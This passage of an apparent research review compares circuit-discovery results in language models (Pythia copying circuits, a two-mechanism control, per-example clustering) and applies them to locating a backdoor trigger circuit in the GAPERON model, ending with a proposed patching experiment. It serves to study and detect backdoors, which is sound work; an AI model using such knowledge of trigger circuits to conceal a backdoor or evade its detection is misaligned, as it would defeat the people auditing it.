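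Wu, Tonin and Cevher also compared differently worded prompts for the same task. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. They conclude that different templates activate different circuits, and that it may not be possible to find a complete circuit for a task. But two circuits with little overlap could still compute the same thing.

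### 75 circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests what such differences mean. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues gave Pythia models five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again. The models had to continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single band of frequency in Pythia's training data, and the researchers matched the bands for word length. The fifth, a control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. In the counterfactual, other words from the same band replaced the repeated five words, which left the model with no pattern to copy.

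They searched with ACDC, which replaces connections one at a time and drops those whose replacement hardly changes the output. They ran three searches in each of five conditions on each of five models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

The circuits seemed specialized. In the four larger models, low-frequency words produced larger circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, these circuits contained 3.2% of all connections, compared with 2.5% for the most frequent words. Circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index.

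But on average, the circuits were only 2 or 3 percentage points less accurate on other bands than on their own. In models above 70M parameters, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The connections that appeared in all five kept only 14% of the circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b. A researcher who wants the part of a trigger circuit that survives several counterfactuals should therefore be wary of keeping only the connections found every time.

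Much of the variation between circuits was noise. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches of the same band. Yet across the five models, circuits from repeated searches worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. This is good evidence that each search finds one of many interchangeable circuits.

Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks:

- Bayat Makou and colleagues exchanged residual streams between bands at the final position, and the output followed the new target at least 94% of the time in models above 70M. But they report this at the most effective layer, which was the last layer in two of those four models. Copying the residual stream there brings the answer with it, however the model computed it.
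- They report that connections specific to one band helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. In all five models, however, the gain on the circuit's own band equals the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit. This suggests that the test added everything outside the core, including connections shared with other bands, which would make the high figure unsurprising.
- Transfer was uneven. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from low-frequency words were 92.1% accurate on high-frequency words, but circuits from high-frequency words were only 71.7% accurate in the other direction. The size of the circuits may explain this, but it does mean that the smaller ones left out connections that help with rarer words.

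Accuracy also depended on the method of testing. Keeping every output of each component in the strict core, instead of only the selected connections, raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. But in the John and Mary circuit, Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they tested connections, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

Another 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, transferred well between bands, and the connections shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger for agreement, which suggests that the size difference was specific to the copying task.

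### A control with two real mechanisms

To check that their test wouldn't find every pair of circuits interchangeable, Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten tiny transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant it should answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads damaged copying while removing MLPs damaged the memorized answers, so the two rules depended on different parts of the model.

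In those six models, repeated circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211 and were 57.7% accurate on the other rule. Guessing would have given about 50%, because each test compared the two rules' answers. The same procedure can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

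The cue is closer to a trigger than anything in the copying task, since changing one token changes the correct behavior. But the counterfactuals in this control kept the cue and replaced the other words, so the circuits show how the model carries out each rule, not how it recognizes which rule to follow. Finding the part of the model that recognizes the cue would require patching between prompts with different cues.

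### Why copying rare words differs from responding to a trigger

In the copying task, rare and common words require the same computation, so it isn't surprising that one mechanism handles both. But replacing a trigger with a common word changes what the model does. The copying results therefore give little reason to assume that two different circuits for a trigger are equivalent.

The researchers also left the rarest band of words out of the main comparison, because only 97 words in it met the requirements. Even those were single tokens, whereas the GAPERON trigger is a rare sequence of mostly familiar fragments.

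Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and the counterfactuals together, because both came from the same band. Their study shows that different circuits can do the same job, but not what happens when only the counterfactual changes. They also acknowledge that they tested one model family, relied mainly on one search method, ran three searches per condition and used circuits that did not distinguish between token positions. The last limitation would be serious for a trigger.

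### Letting the examples define the circuits

A single circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object is in which box and searched for one circuit for both in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as high as the scores of circuits found for each task alone. But the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 70% in just one, and 2% in neither.

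They then compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs whose circuits transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those with transfer in one direction, and 0.45 for those with none.

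To address this, they calculate each connection's score separately for every example, group examples with similar scores, and search for one circuit per group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested by checking whether each group's circuit works on the other groups' examples.

The same method could sort counterfactuals for a trigger. A researcher would pair each triggered prompt with several fake triggers and several sets of common words, then group the pairs by their scores. If the groups separate fake triggers from common words, patching with the two kinds of string probably measures different things. If one fake trigger forms its own group, it may be setting off the backdoor. This works only if the grouping step has no information about which string each pair used.

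### The two GAPERON studies side by side

Kulumba and colleagues used noise for most of their work on the 8B model and emphasized early composition of the trigger and the final MLP. Lasnier and colleagues used fake triggers and emphasized attention heads in later layers. It is tempting to attribute this to the counterfactual, but the studies differ in many other ways:

| | Kulumba and colleagues | Lasnier and colleagues |
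|---|---|---|
| Main counterfactual | Random vectors in place of the trigger's embeddings | Ten fake Latin triggers |
| Output measure | French minus English logits, as a share of the gap between runs | Change in log probability of the continuation's first token |
| Heads patched one at a time | 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 | Heads in every layer |
| MLPs | Every layer | None |
| Activation patched into each head | From the triggered run of the same prompt | Average over all triggered runs |
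| Prompts | 100, from the pretraining data | 1,000, from after the training data ends |

Much of the difference comes from which components each study patched. Kulumba and colleagues could not have found an important head in layer 27 in a search that stopped at layer 6, and Lasnier and colleagues could not have found the final MLP without patching MLPs. Where the searches overlapped, the results often agree. Both studies found that the trigger's signal reaches its last token early. Kulumba and colleagues also found that layer 17 had the largest effect of any attention layer, and Lasnier and colleagues found that head 26 in that layer stood out for both triggers.

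The results for layer 27 are harder to reconcile. With fake triggers as the counterfactual, its head 17 was among the strongest for both triggers. But Kulumba and colleagues, who patched each layer's whole attention output, singled out only layer 17. Noise may have hidden the head's effect, or other heads in layer 27 may have canceled it out. The head may also mainly raise the probability of the continuation's first word without favoring French words in general. The published results can't distinguish these possibilities.

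Kulumba and colleagues' comparison of noise with common words is still the best evidence on the effect of changing only the counterfactual. It casts doubt on their account of early composition but not on the prominence of the final MLP. We don't know how fake triggers would compare with noise or common words.

### An experiment that isolates the counterfactual

The experiment should keep the model, passages, components and scoring the same and change only the replacement string. The researcher would first check that none of the candidate strings (noise, common words and fake triggers) switches the language, then compare them. For each type of replacement, the researcher would patch all 1,024 heads, all 32 MLPs and the residual stream at all 32 layers, at the trigger's last token. This takes 1,088 patches per prompt.

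Running each patch twice, once with the activation from the same prompt and once with an average over other triggered prompts, would show the effect of averaging. With three counterfactuals, this comes to 6,528 runs per prompt, or about 650,000 short runs for 100 prompts. Both output measures can be calculated from the same runs, so comparing them takes no extra runs.

| Result | Likely source of the disagreement |
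|---|---|
| Late heads rank high only with fake triggers | The counterfactual |
| Late heads rank high only with averaged activations | Averaging |
| Late heads rank high only by log probability | The output measure |
| Late heads and the final MLP rank high every time | The choice of components in the original studies |

The whole procedure needs repeating on the same passages with new noise, new common words and new fakes. If the rankings from two sets of fakes differ from each other as much as they differ from the noise rankings, the experiment gives no evidence that the kind of counterfactual matters. Any percentages should appear with the raw changes in both measures. Patching layer 27's whole attention output as well would show whether its heads cancel one another.
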